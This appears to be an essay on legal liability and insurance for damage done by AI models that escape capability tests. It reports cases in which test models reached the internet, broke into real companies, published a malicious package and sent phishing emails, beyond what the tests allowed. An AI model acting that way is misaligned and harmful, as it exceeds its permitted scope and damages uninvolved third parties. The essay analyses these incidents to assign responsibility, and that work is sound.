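The best-known federal bill is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for unreasonable design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The design and warning claims resemble negligence, while the defective-condition claim is closer to strict liability. Companies that deploy someone else's system would be liable mainly when they substantially changed or deliberately misused it.

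The bill's sponsors were mainly thinking of chatbots that harm their users. Warnings and promises make sense for someone who buys a product but mean little to a clinic that has never heard of the model. It is therefore unclear how much the bill would help outsiders harmed by an internal test.

A bill introduced in Rhode Island's senate in 2025 would have suited these victims better. It would have made developers strictly liable to people who were not using the model, for conduct by the model that would count as negligence or an intentional wrong if a person did it. A break-in by the model would have qualified regardless of what the engineers knew. The bill did not pass that year.

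Interest in liability spread in Washington after the Hugging Face attack. At the end of September 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Including users would matter for capability testing because a contractor or university that runs someone else's model is a user. Criminal liability would frighten executives but wouldn't pay for repairs. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that the present Congress doesn't pass before it ends on 3 January 2027.

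The Trump administration has tended to favor holding AI companies liable over writing new rules for them. In October it ordered them to help repair the damage from their incidents, which is more direct than any lawsuit but falls short of a right to full payment. Relying on liability appeals to people who think regulation would slow the companies down, because it lets engineers choose their own precautions. But it works only if the companies actually have to pay. Under present law, a tester that carelessly causes a break-in can still make a respectable argument that others should bear most of the resulting costs.

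Congress could fix much of this with a narrow amendment that lets the owner of a computer recover losses from a tester whose model broke in, without having to prove intent. Federal law already has a definition of loss that covers investigation, repair and interrupted service. Hugging Face, or the clinic, would no longer have to argue about whether a hacked server is physically damaged. The amendment would not cover customers and firms that depended on the victim, and lawmakers would still have to choose between negligence and strict liability.

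## Dividing the loss among developers, contractors, governments and victims

A victim with a clear right to sue still needs a defendant that can pay. A test may involve a developer, a contractor and a government body, and the party most at fault may have the least money.

### When one wrongdoer can't pay

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers that caused it. A wrongdoer that has paid more than its share can bring a contribution claim to recover the excess from the others. Under several-only liability, each wrongdoer owes only its own share.

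Suppose a model escapes from a test and causes a victim $40 million of recoverable loss. A jury finds the contractor 70% at fault for leaving an internet connection open and the developer 30% at fault for never checking. The contractor's share is $28 million, but the contractor has only $5 million. The developer's share is $12 million, which it can easily afford.

Under joint and several liability, the victim can demand the full $40 million from the developer. The developer can then claim a $28 million contribution from the contractor but collects only $5 million. Under several-only liability, the victim gets only $17 million, with $12 million from the developer and $5 million from the contractor.

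| | Joint and several | Several-only |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor pays in the end | $5 million | $5 million |
| Developer pays in the end | $35 million | $12 million |
| Victim collects | $40 million | $17 million |
| Victim's uncompensated loss | nothing | $23 million |

The contractor fails to pay $23 million of its share under either liability rule. The developer pays that amount under joint and several liability, while the victim goes uncompensated for it under several-only liability.

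The victim wasn't at fault and had no chance to look at the contractor's accounts or pick a different contractor. That is a reason to make the developer pay 87.5% of the loss, though the developer could complain that it was only 30% at fault.

American states differ on this. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as repair bills. Texas generally applies it only to a defendant more than 50% at fault, so the victim in this example would get $17 million there. Florida has mostly abolished joint and several liability.

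Joint and several liability doesn't help the victim if the developer did nothing wrong, because a company isn't normally liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. Courts make an exception for some especially dangerous work. In *Honeywill and Stein v. Larkin Brothers* (1934), an English company hired photographers to take pictures inside a cinema, and their magnesium flash set fire to the curtains. The Court of Appeal held that the company was liable to the cinema's owners and could recover the money from the photographers. The exception might cover a hacking test with the safeguards off, though later English judges have read it narrowly.

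Contracts can also change who ultimately bears the loss. An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover another's liability. If the contractor has promised to indemnify the developer for everything, the promise is still worth only $5 million. If the developer has promised to indemnify the contractor, the developer ends up paying all $40 million. Under several-only liability, the developer's promise could let the victim recover in full, because the contractor could use the developer's money to pay its $28 million share.

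Contractors may try to limit what they owe their customers. In 2025 National Law Review cited a study in which 88% of AI vendors capped their liability, often at the monthly subscription fee. If a testing contractor had a similar cap, the developer might recover only a few weeks' fees rather than $5 million. In *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (Zick, 2026), the law firm Foley Hoag advises settling containment and indemnities in the contract before anything goes wrong.

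### The tests run by Irregular

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached real systems during tests that Irregular ran. Irregular says the four companies' breaches were part of the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, therefore sees them as mainly a matter of managing a supplier.

The companies describe the cause slightly differently, in ways that would matter to a jury dividing up the fault. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). OpenAI (2026) also blamed a misconfigured test environment, which let its models reach the internet though their instructions said they couldn't.

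Anthropic accepted more of the blame. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and concedes that both could have checked the internet paths beforehand and watched the logs more closely. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a promise about engineering rather than an offer to pay.

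Google said its incident hadn't warranted disclosure, because the model did no damage and stopped once it recognised its mistake. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), the company likened the process to a bug bounty, a reward that a business offers to people who find flaws in its systems. That comparison implies that the three companies might owe Google money, but nobody has reported that they had invited Google's model in.

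Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* blames "human oversight" for a fictional company name that matched a real domain, and says internet access was unintentionally on. It also says customers' evaluations typically have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, blamed human error and time pressure in November, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. If the developers set those deadlines, a jury might shift some of the fault to them.

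Irregular also traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. Irregular may be counting the open connection as one problem, but three badly isolated scenarios would look more careless than one.

Several customers' models attacked the same real domain, according to Irregular. If the domain's owner had to rebuild a server that three developers' models had entered, it would be hard to work out how much each developer owed. California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his. The domain's owner could make the same argument against the developers if each had been careless, although computer logs may make it easier to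 tell which model caused the damage.

Irregular has about 35 employees, and investors valued it at $450 million last year, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. It raised $80 million in one funding round, so it could probably pay a $2 million repair bill. But a mistake in a shared test environment can produce several claims at once. Four losses like the one in the invented case would leave it owing $112 million.

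None of Irregular's contracts with these developers appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell who promised to indemnify whom. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when a reporter asked whether any affected organisation was considering legal action. Anthropic said in July that it was working with two of the three organisations to repair the damage, but it didn't mention compensation. Any of the companies may have paid victims privately.

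### Should the developer pay alone?

A legislature could make the developer the only party liable to outsiders, as nuclear liability law does with reactor operators. The developer controls the model, decides whether to hand it over with its classifiers off, and can usually pay for the harm. It also chooses the contractor, so it can insist on an inspection, allow more time, or refuse to hire a firm that couldn't cover its share of a loss. The victim would have one defendant and wouldn't need to know which party configured each part of the test.

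Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host or deploy a model may deserve some of it when their choices contribute to the harm (Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*).

The main argument for keeping the contractor liable is that it controls the test environment. The developer depends on infrastructure that it often can't inspect, as SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out. In the invented case, suppose a $200,000 check would have removed a 5% chance of the escape. If the escape would cost the contractor $5 million, the check reduces its expected loss by $250,000, so it has a reason to pay for the check. If the law makes only the developer liable, the contractor loses that reason unless its contract restores it.

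A contractor also has a reputation to protect, but customers may not punish even a serious mistake heavily. OpenAI and Anthropic said they were still working with Irregular after the breaches. Customers have few other specialist firms to switch to, and a contractor that has just fixed a problem may be safer than one that hasn't discovered it yet.

Existing law can sometimes hold a contractor liable to a victim with whom it has no contract. After the data breach at the hotel company Marriott, a court considered claims against Accenture, which had helped run the compromised security systems. The privacy professionals' association IAPP says Accenture's close involvement was a significant factor in the ruling, and suggests that duties to third parties may override contract clauses meant to limit a vendor's risk.

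Joint and several liability seems better than making the developer alone liable. The victim can still collect everything from the developer, and the contractor can still lose money. The disadvantage is the cost of a second lawsuit, in which the developer sues the contractor to recover part of what it paid. If the developer spends $2 million on lawyers to recover $5 million, much of the benefit disappears.

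Better records would make that lawsuit cheaper, because a developer could use them to show fairly quickly who had left the connection open. SC Media recommends that contractors keep a dated record of the network settings and safeguards used in each run. It also recommends that they tell a customer about any serious defect in an environment the customer used, even if the defect was found in someone else's test.

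### When the tester is a government

Government testers also make deliberate choices about containment. For a test in July, the UK AI Security Institute switched off the classifiers and turned on live internet access so the agents could work more like real attackers. OpenAI says the institute did not explicitly tell the agents how they could use the open internet. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 sent phishing emails to real developers, according to Martin.

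Until 1947, people had no general right to sue the British Crown for a tort. The Crown Proceedings Act of that year made it liable for wrongs by its servants and agents, much as a private employer would be. Someone harmed by the institute would normally sue the government department it belongs to. Courts can't order the seizure of Crown property to enforce a judgment, but the department has a duty to pay.

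The closest British precedent for an escaped model is probably *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht Co.* (1970). Seven boys from a young offenders' institution were camping on an island with three officers, who allegedly went to bed and left them unsupervised. The boys took a yacht and ran it into another one. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could owe the second yacht's owner a duty of care. Given that ruling, the government would struggle to argue that nobody is responsible for an escaped model. The victim would still face the rule against recovering pure economic loss.

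An American victim would probably have to sue in Britain. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a man in Maryland accused the Ethiopian government of infecting his computer with spyware. A US appeals court dismissed the case because part of the alleged wrong had happened abroad. A lawsuit over an AI that escaped from a computer in London into one in Ohio would face the same difficulty.

The US Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, with several exceptions. The most important one here covers discretionary functions. Courts first ask whether officials had a choice or had to follow a specific rule. If they had a choice, courts ask whether it was the kind of decision that involves weighing public policy. If it was, the government isn't liable, even if the officials made the decision carelessly.

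If a federal agency had run the British test, this protection would probably cover its decision to allow internet access, because that decision required weighing realism against risk. It would not cover breaking a written rule that required officials to disconnect the machines. Forgetting to tell the agents what was off limits is a less clear case, and a victim could argue that it was ordinary carelessness rather than a policy decision.

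Even without that exception, the act does not allow strict liability claims, as the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about sonic boom damage. It doesn't cover the negligence of independent contractors, so if an agency hired a firm like Irregular, the victim might have to sue the firm. It also doesn't cover injuries suffered in foreign countries.

Government immunity can leave the same shortfall as a contractor that has no money. If the contractor were instead a federal agency, 70% at fault but immune from suit, the developer would owe the full $40 million under joint and several liability and usually could not seek contribution from the agency. Under several-only liability, the victim would get $12 million, the developer's 30% share.

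If a public body ran the test and caused the loss, objections to bailing out AI companies don't apply, because taxpayers are then paying a debt the state owes for its own wrongdoing. The victim shouldn't have to prove financial need or wait for a legislature to approve discretionary aid.

In 1947, fertiliser made under a government programme exploded in Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The Supreme Court rejected the victims' claims under the discretionary-function exception in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953). Congress voted to compensate them two years later.

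Liability may give a government agency less reason to be careful than it gives a company. A central fund usually pays judgments under the Federal Tort Claims Act, so the agency that ran the test may lose none of its own budget. Charging the agency part of the judgment would give its managers more reason to check the test's containment.

### When the victim's security was weak

Irregular says that the real domain lacked several common security practices and that most leading models could easily exploit it. Anthropic reports that its models got in through weak passwords and other basic flaws. A tester could use facts like these to argue for paying less.

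Victims whose own carelessness contributed to their harm may recover less or nothing, depending on where they sue. California only reduces the damages, but most states reject the claim altogether if the victim was mostly to blame, and a few, including Alabama and Virginia, traditionally reject a negligence claim if the victim's carelessness contributed at all.

A weakness in a victim's security should reduce its compensation only if similar organisations would ordinarily have fixed it to keep out criminals and fixing it would have prevented some of the harm. A company that left "admin" as the password on its customer database should probably lose part of its claim, but a company without two-factor login should lose nothing if the model got in through an unrelated flaw.

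The amount of caution expected of a victim should also depend on its business. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package, and a security company's scanner automatically installed it and exposed the company's credentials. People might reasonably expect more caution from a company that examines suspicious software for a living than from a clinic.

Now suppose a hospital installs security updates promptly, requires two-factor login and keeps good backups, but an unreleased model finds a flaw that nobody knew about and causes the $40 million loss. The hospital should recover everything, even if the tester argues that a more expensive monitoring service would have caught the intrusion. Ordinary security standards reflect known attackers, and the hospital had no way of knowing what the new model could do.

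If the flaw becomes public after the test and the hospital ignores the software maker's fix for six months, it could be fair to reduce the hospital's compensation for a second escape through the same flaw.

A victim's fault can also affect who covers the money a contractor can't pay. Suppose the victim is 10% at fault for a $40 million loss, the developer 30% and the contractor 60%, and the contractor can pay only $5 million of the $24 million it owes. Under joint and several liability, the developer covers the missing $19 million, and the victim collects $36 million. The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model statute from 1977, offers a compromise in which the developer and the victim share the missing $19 million in proportion to their fault, so the victim collects $31.25 million. This seems reasonable when the victim was careless, but it makes it more important not to blame a hospital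 for failing to stop a model that nobody outside the laboratory had seen.

### Small researchers and customers' contracts

Full liability is hardest to defend for a small independent researcher. Suppose one has $50,000 in savings and runs a test with a 1% chance of causing a $2 million loss. The expected harm is $20,000, but the researcher's expected payment is $500. The researcher therefore has little financial reason to spend much on containment, yet the 1% chance of losing everything may lead them to give up testing. If the loss occurs, the victim gets $50,000 and bears the remaining $1.95 million.

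Developers could indemnify researchers they invite to test a model, provided the researchers follow agreed containment rules. The developer would have to pay victims directly, because otherwise they might still go uncompensated if the researcher lacks the money. The indemnity wouldn't cover someone who downloads an open model and tests it without asking anybody.

The US Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 generally protects a non-profit's volunteers from liability for ordinary negligence, but doesn't protect the non-profit itself. A similar rule could spare an individual researcher and leave the university or charity liable. If the researcher worked alone, the victim would have no organisation to claim against and would need another source of compensation.

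Standard commercial terms may instead shift losses from the developer to its customers. Under a copy of Anthropic's consumer terms, users are responsible for their inputs and for the actions they direct Claude to take. Its commercial terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, require business customers to cover certain third-party claims, including claims related to use that violates Anthropic's policies. A university that ran an unapproved hacking test through an ordinary business account could therefore have to cover the victim's claim against Anthropic.

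Other developers also try to shift responsibility. Meta's terms from 30 October place responsibility for AI errors entirely on customers, according to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. OpenAI's terms for its ChatGPT Business Hub contain a release for claims arising from a business's own agent, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*. Neither set of terms was written mainly for capability tests, but both show how a developer can try to make a customer bear the loss.

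Congress might stop developers from passing the whole loss on to others. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that the proposed AI Agent Accountability Act could make the companies that build agents liable along with those that run them, though this might burden small testers.

A customer's promise to the developer doesn't bind anyone who didn't agree to it. If a clinic has a valid $2 million claim against a developer, it can collect from the developer regardless of what the developer's customer, a university, has signed. The developer can then ask the university for the money, but if the university can't pay, the developer bears the loss.

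## Insurance: whether private cover can carry the loss

A contractor with $5 million can't pay a $28 million judgment, but its insurer might. Liability insurance pays what a policyholder owes others, and usually its legal costs too. Cyber insurance mainly pays a policyholder's own costs after a break-in, such as investigation, data recovery and lost income. Testers need liability insurance, while outsiders are more likely to have cyber insurance, and it matters a good deal which insurer pays.

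### The victim's policy and the tester's policy

Suppose a clinic has cyber insurance with a $250,000 deductible, the part of a loss it pays itself. A model under test breaks into its network, and the clinic spends $2 million on investigation and repair. Its insurer pays $1.75 million without asking the clinic to prove anyone was careless, so the policy is far more useful than a lawsuit in the short run.

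But the tester has paid nothing. The clinic has lost $250,000 and will probably face a higher premium next year, and the insurer has to recover its $1.75 million from its customers. If it has 1,000 similar policyholders, that comes to $1,750 each, though they had no more say in the test than the clinic did.

After paying the clinic's claim, the insurer can sue the tester for causing the loss, a right called subrogation. It is often better placed to sue than the clinic because it employs lawyers who do this regularly, and it can pursue fifty claims together if the same escape hit fifty of its policyholders. However, it takes over only the rights the clinic had, so it faces the same doubts about whether a hacked server counts as damaged property. If it has a 40% chance of recovering the $1.75 million and would spend $500,000 trying, it can expect to gain only $200,000, so it may not sue. A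 clear legal right to repair costs would therefore matter even if every victim were insured.

Typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access whoever or whatever is behind it, according to *When AI Goes Rogue*, by the law firm Stewarts (2026). Exclusions that would have limited cover for a victim like Hugging Face are still uncommon. However, many policies exclude state-sponsored attacks, which could cause a dispute in the first days after AI agents escape, when nobody knows whose they are. The victim's customers are less likely to have cover, because they would usually need a broadly worded policy for income lost when somebody else's systems fail.

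The tester is less certain to be covered. Its cyber policy won't automatically cover an attack on a stranger, and errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes, generally requires a wrongful act by the tester. General liability insurance deals mainly with injury and property damage, and standard American forms don't treat electronic data as tangible property. A general liability insurer might have to pay if an escaped model shut down a ventilator, but not if it forced a hospital to rebuild its servers.

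Many policies also exclude harm that the policyholder caused intentionally. Stewarts thinks the default assumption should be that a company did not intend what its AI agent did on its own, because intent is a state of a human mind. This seems right, but victims have to prove intent or knowledge to win under the statutes against break-ins, and that proof may give the tester's insurer a reason not to pay. This hardly matters when the defendant is as large as OpenAI, but a victim suing a small contractor may do better to allege only carelessness.

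The parties can also disagree about how many events there were. Suppose a tester's insurer pays up to $10 million per event, above a $1 million deductible, and an escape costs four companies $2 million each. The insurer pays $7 million if this was one event and $4 million if it was four. If each company lost $12 million, the insurer would pay $10 million for one event and $40 million for four, unless the policy also had an annual limit. The July attack involved about 700 agents and several services, so a dispute over the number of events could take a long time to resolve.

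### What testers could buy in late 2026

More than 90% of insured AI risk falls under policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, according to figures from the insurance broker Aon in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Insurers call this silent cover. It can be valuable to a policyholder, but insurers haven't charged for the risk and may remove the cover at renewal.

Insurers have begun to exclude harm from generative AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US market, published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from the technology, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had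 filed 2,369 exclusions of this kind in 49 states by mid-2026. That number probably exaggerates the change, because a filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion. AIG, for example, says it adopts the standard forms automatically.

The insurer Berkley has a much wider exclusion. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes it as excluding any claim attributable to the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". A tester whose policy had this clause would have almost no cover for an escape. If a hacked company had the same clause and its customers sued it for poor security, its insurer could also refuse to pay because somebody else's AI had done the hacking.

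Most cyber insurers, by contrast, now promise to cover break-ins that involve AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* But a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 of it available for an AI claim.

Some insurers sell specialist AI policies. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. From January 2027 Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized American businesses a policy for agents that exceed their authority, expose data or act without approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. These products may suit ordinary businesses better than testers. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the policyholder can't explain.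 An unreleased prototype with its refusals reduced could easily fall outside both kinds of policy.

Suitable cover of $50 million would easily pay a $2 million repair bill, but much larger losses are the problem. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the reporters that the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he gains if people worry about the shortage, but the developers describe it similarly.

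Anthropic did so in October, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. It warned that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and potentially of the whole industry (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It added that it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all (National Law Review, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). Companies have good reason to list every conceivable risk, because shareholders may sue over one they left out. But the filing also contains facts as well as possible risks, including that Anthropic has given indemnities with no upper limit and that its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

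OpenAI's cover is harder to establish. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) put it at up to $300 million for emerging AI risks but noted that people disputed the figure. OpenAI was then considering setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Setting money aside is a reasonable way to prepare for a large bill, but it transfers none of the risk.

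Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a backward step and that it will advise clients to leave insurers that do so. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, also wants more cover, to encourage businesses to use AI. But insurers have a good reason to be cautious. An Aon executive quoted by Infosecurity Magazine said that the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 connected claims caused by one AI provider's error. Insurance depends on most policyholders not suffering large losses at the same time, and a single escaped model could cause such losses for thousands of them within hours.

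### When a loss exceeds everything a firm owns

A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a firm takes too little care, because it ignores the part of the harm it can't pay for.

Suppose a firm is worth $1 billion and its tests have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss. The expected harm is $50 million a year. The firm can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year.

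A precaution costing $10 million a year would halve the annual chance of a $50 billion loss to 0.05%. This would save society $25 million a year in expectation, so the firm ought to take the precaution. But the firm has only $1 billion to lose, so it would save only $0.5 million a year and be $9.5 million worse off. Strict liability does not solve this, because a firm with $1 billion cannot pay $50 billion under any rule about fault.

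Compulsory insurance might give a firm a financial reason to take precautions. If the law requires the firm to buy liability cover, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected payout, the firm pays less for cover when it takes precautions that reduce that payout.

| Compulsory cover | Yearly premium without the precaution | Yearly premium with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
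| $300 million | $300,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |

The saving on the premium pays for the precaution only once the cover reaches $20 billion, which is 400 times the $50 million limit of Munich Re's policy. If the firm would also lose its own $1 billion in the disaster, $19 billion of cover is enough. Requiring $50 million of cover would be worthwhile because it would pay a clinic's repair bill, but it would give the firm almost no incentive to prevent the disaster.

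Anthropic, unlike this firm, could pay for a $50 billion loss, at least on paper. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that it had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026. But it has also committed to spending around $450 billion on computing over the next seven to ten years, and if it failed, its suppliers would compete with the victims for its remaining assets. Still, a developer with more than $130 billion has a strong financial reason to prevent a $50 billion accident. The judgment-proof problem is much worse for testing contractors, start-ups and universities, and even Anthropic would have it for losses in the hundreds of billions.

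A legislature could require anyone who runs the most dangerous tests to carry $20 billion of cover. No insurer would currently sell that much, so the law would in effect ban those tests for anyone who couldn't provide the $20 billion themselves. A ban may be right for a badly isolated test of a very dangerous model. For most tests it would be far too strict, and lawmakers would have to set a lower requirement or have the state guarantee losses above what private insurers will cover.

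### Whether insurers make testers safer

The table assumes that the insurer knows whether the firm has taken the precaution. If it doesn't know, insurance can make matters worse.

The tester described earlier has a 5% chance of causing a $20 million loss and could cut that chance to 1% by spending $0.3 million on containment. Without insurance, it buys the containment. With full insurance at a fixed premium of $1 million, it saves $0.3 million by skipping the containment, and the insurer pays for any escape. This is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else will pay for the harm. The insurer can fix it by charging $0.2 million to testers with good containment and $1 million to those without, but only if it can tell them apart. A deductible would also work, but it would have to be at least $7.5 million to make containment worth buying, and few small contractors could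 afford that.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh moral hazard, the weakening of a policyholder's reason to be careful once insured. To encourage care, insurers carry out inspections, adjust prices, set conditions, refuse bad risks or decline claims from policyholders who broke the terms. They can also pay for safety research.

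He expects insurers to do the most good with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customers. Test escapes fit this description well. A company that sells dangerous toasters loses customers, so the market already punishes it to some extent. But a developer whose model breaks into a stranger's computers may lose none, as Irregular's continued business suggests, so an insurer has more to correct.

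Insurers may underprice a risk to win customers, neglect inspections because a competitor would benefit from the findings, or accept a completed checklist as proof of safety. Some have encouraged policyholders to hide information that could be used in court. Trout thinks AI developers need a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. It would cover the few leading developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and the law would require them to join. He would not let a developer meet this requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that the developer owns and that covers no one else, because the money at risk would still be the developer's own.

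If Anthropic and OpenAI belonged to the same mutual, Anthropic would have money at stake in OpenAI's tests. It would want to see OpenAI's containment, and its engineers would know what to look for. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that such an insurer enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. But the members would also share an interest in keeping standards cheap to meet and incidents quiet, and a handful of companies can agree on that quite easily, so a regulator would have to watch the mutual. Both proposals also come from people at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, although Trout says that it didn't fund his research.

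*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical account of what insurers would do. Its authors include people from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, though not all of them endorse every claim. They point out that insurers usually start with small policies and learn from the claims. This is too slow for AI, because the length of task that agents can complete is doubling about every four months, and last year's losses are a poor guide to next year's models. They suggest basing prices on the results of performance tests and simulated attacks.

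This is sensible for ordinary business users, but it leaves out part of a tester's risk, because a test score measures what the model can do and an escape also depends on how well the model is contained. An inspector would have to check the network. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about an internet connection, and an insurer with $20 million at stake would probably have asked who had checked it. A simple condition such as "no run starts until two people have confirmed that the machines are offline" might have prevented several of the year's escapes.

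Shared data would also help. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool information about incidents in one database. Irregular tested models for four developers, and an insurer that covered all four developers could have warned the other three after the first claim. But insurers may never see the most useful facts if lawyers control the incident reports.

Insurers don't currently seem to be examining AI risk very closely. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

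### What happened with fuel tanks, cars and anaesthetics

The most relevant evidence comes from leaking fuel tanks at petrol stations. American law requires owners of underground fuel tanks to show they can pay to clean up a leak, and many states set up public funds to cover them, usually at the same price whatever the risk of a leak. Michigan closed its fund to new leaks in 1995, so owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for old and leak-prone tanks. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White followed individual petrol stations over 14 years and compared Michigan with states that kept their funds. They found that the switch cut leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 leaks in eight years, a benefit of more than $400 million.

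This is good evidence that pricing can work, because the comparison with other states rules out many other explanations. It is less clear that the result would carry over to dangerous capability tests. Michigan had thousands of similar tanks, and an insurer could learn a lot about a tank from its age and construction. There are far fewer dangerous capability tests, and nobody has data on how often a new model escapes a given type of containment.

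Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia's *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004) studied American states from 1970 to 1998, when many made car insurance compulsory. It estimated that each percentage point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by about 2%. Drivers with little to lose had apparently been careful partly because they were uninsured. The estimate assumes that the new laws affected deaths only through insurance, which may not be quite true, since states often change several traffic laws at once. But it suggests that lawmakers shouldn't make cover compulsory for AI tests and simply hope that insurers will inspect them.

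Closer monitoring seems to help. In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman examined a programme in which drivers let an American insurer record their driving in the hope of a discount. They found that drivers became about 30% safer while the insurer was watching. An insurer could similarly ask a tester for live network logs, and the tester's engineers might also be more careful if they knew that someone outside the company would read the logs.

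Anaesthesia is the usual example of learning from claims. From 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists collected insurers' files on settled malpractice claims, looked for patterns and used what it found to improve practice. The US Institute of Medicine reported in *To Err Is Human* (2000) that deaths had fallen from about 2 in 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 or 300,000. Trout and colleagues credit the project with part of this improvement.

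It probably did help, but it is hard to tell how much, because there was no comparison group and drugs, training and equipment improved in the same years. Even the benefit of the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood and became standard in this period, is hard to demonstrate. A Danish trial with 20,802 patients found no significant reduction in deaths or serious complications. But at a death rate of 2 in 10,000, one would expect only about two deaths in each half of the trial, so it was far too small to show whether the oximeter prevents deaths. The same problem will make it even harder to prove that insurers prevent rare AI disasters.

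Cyber insurance is the closest line of business to test escapes, and its record is mediocre. For years, American insurers sold policies on the basis of short questionnaires. Then ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, became much more common, and losses on standalone cyber policies rose from about 47% of premiums in 2019 to about 73% in 2020. Many insurers raised prices and required precautions such as two-factor login only after this run of expensive claims. Waiting for claims before tightening standards would be a bad way to handle a $50 billion risk.

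### Weil's punitive damages

Weil has proposed a remedy for losses that no insurer will cover. A court can't collect $50 billion from a bankrupt firm after a catastrophe, so he would have courts charge the firm for the risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages when it causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse. Punitive damages are damages beyond the victim's actual loss. American courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

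In the invented example, the expected harm is $50 million a year, of which the firm bears $1 million. The other $49 million falls on people who can't prevent the disaster. Suppose the firm has one near miss every ten years, such as a model that spreads through one hospital's network and would have spread through hundreds if an engineer hadn't noticed. To shift that $49 million a year to the firm, courts would have to award $490 million for each near miss. The firm could pay that because it is worth $1 billion.

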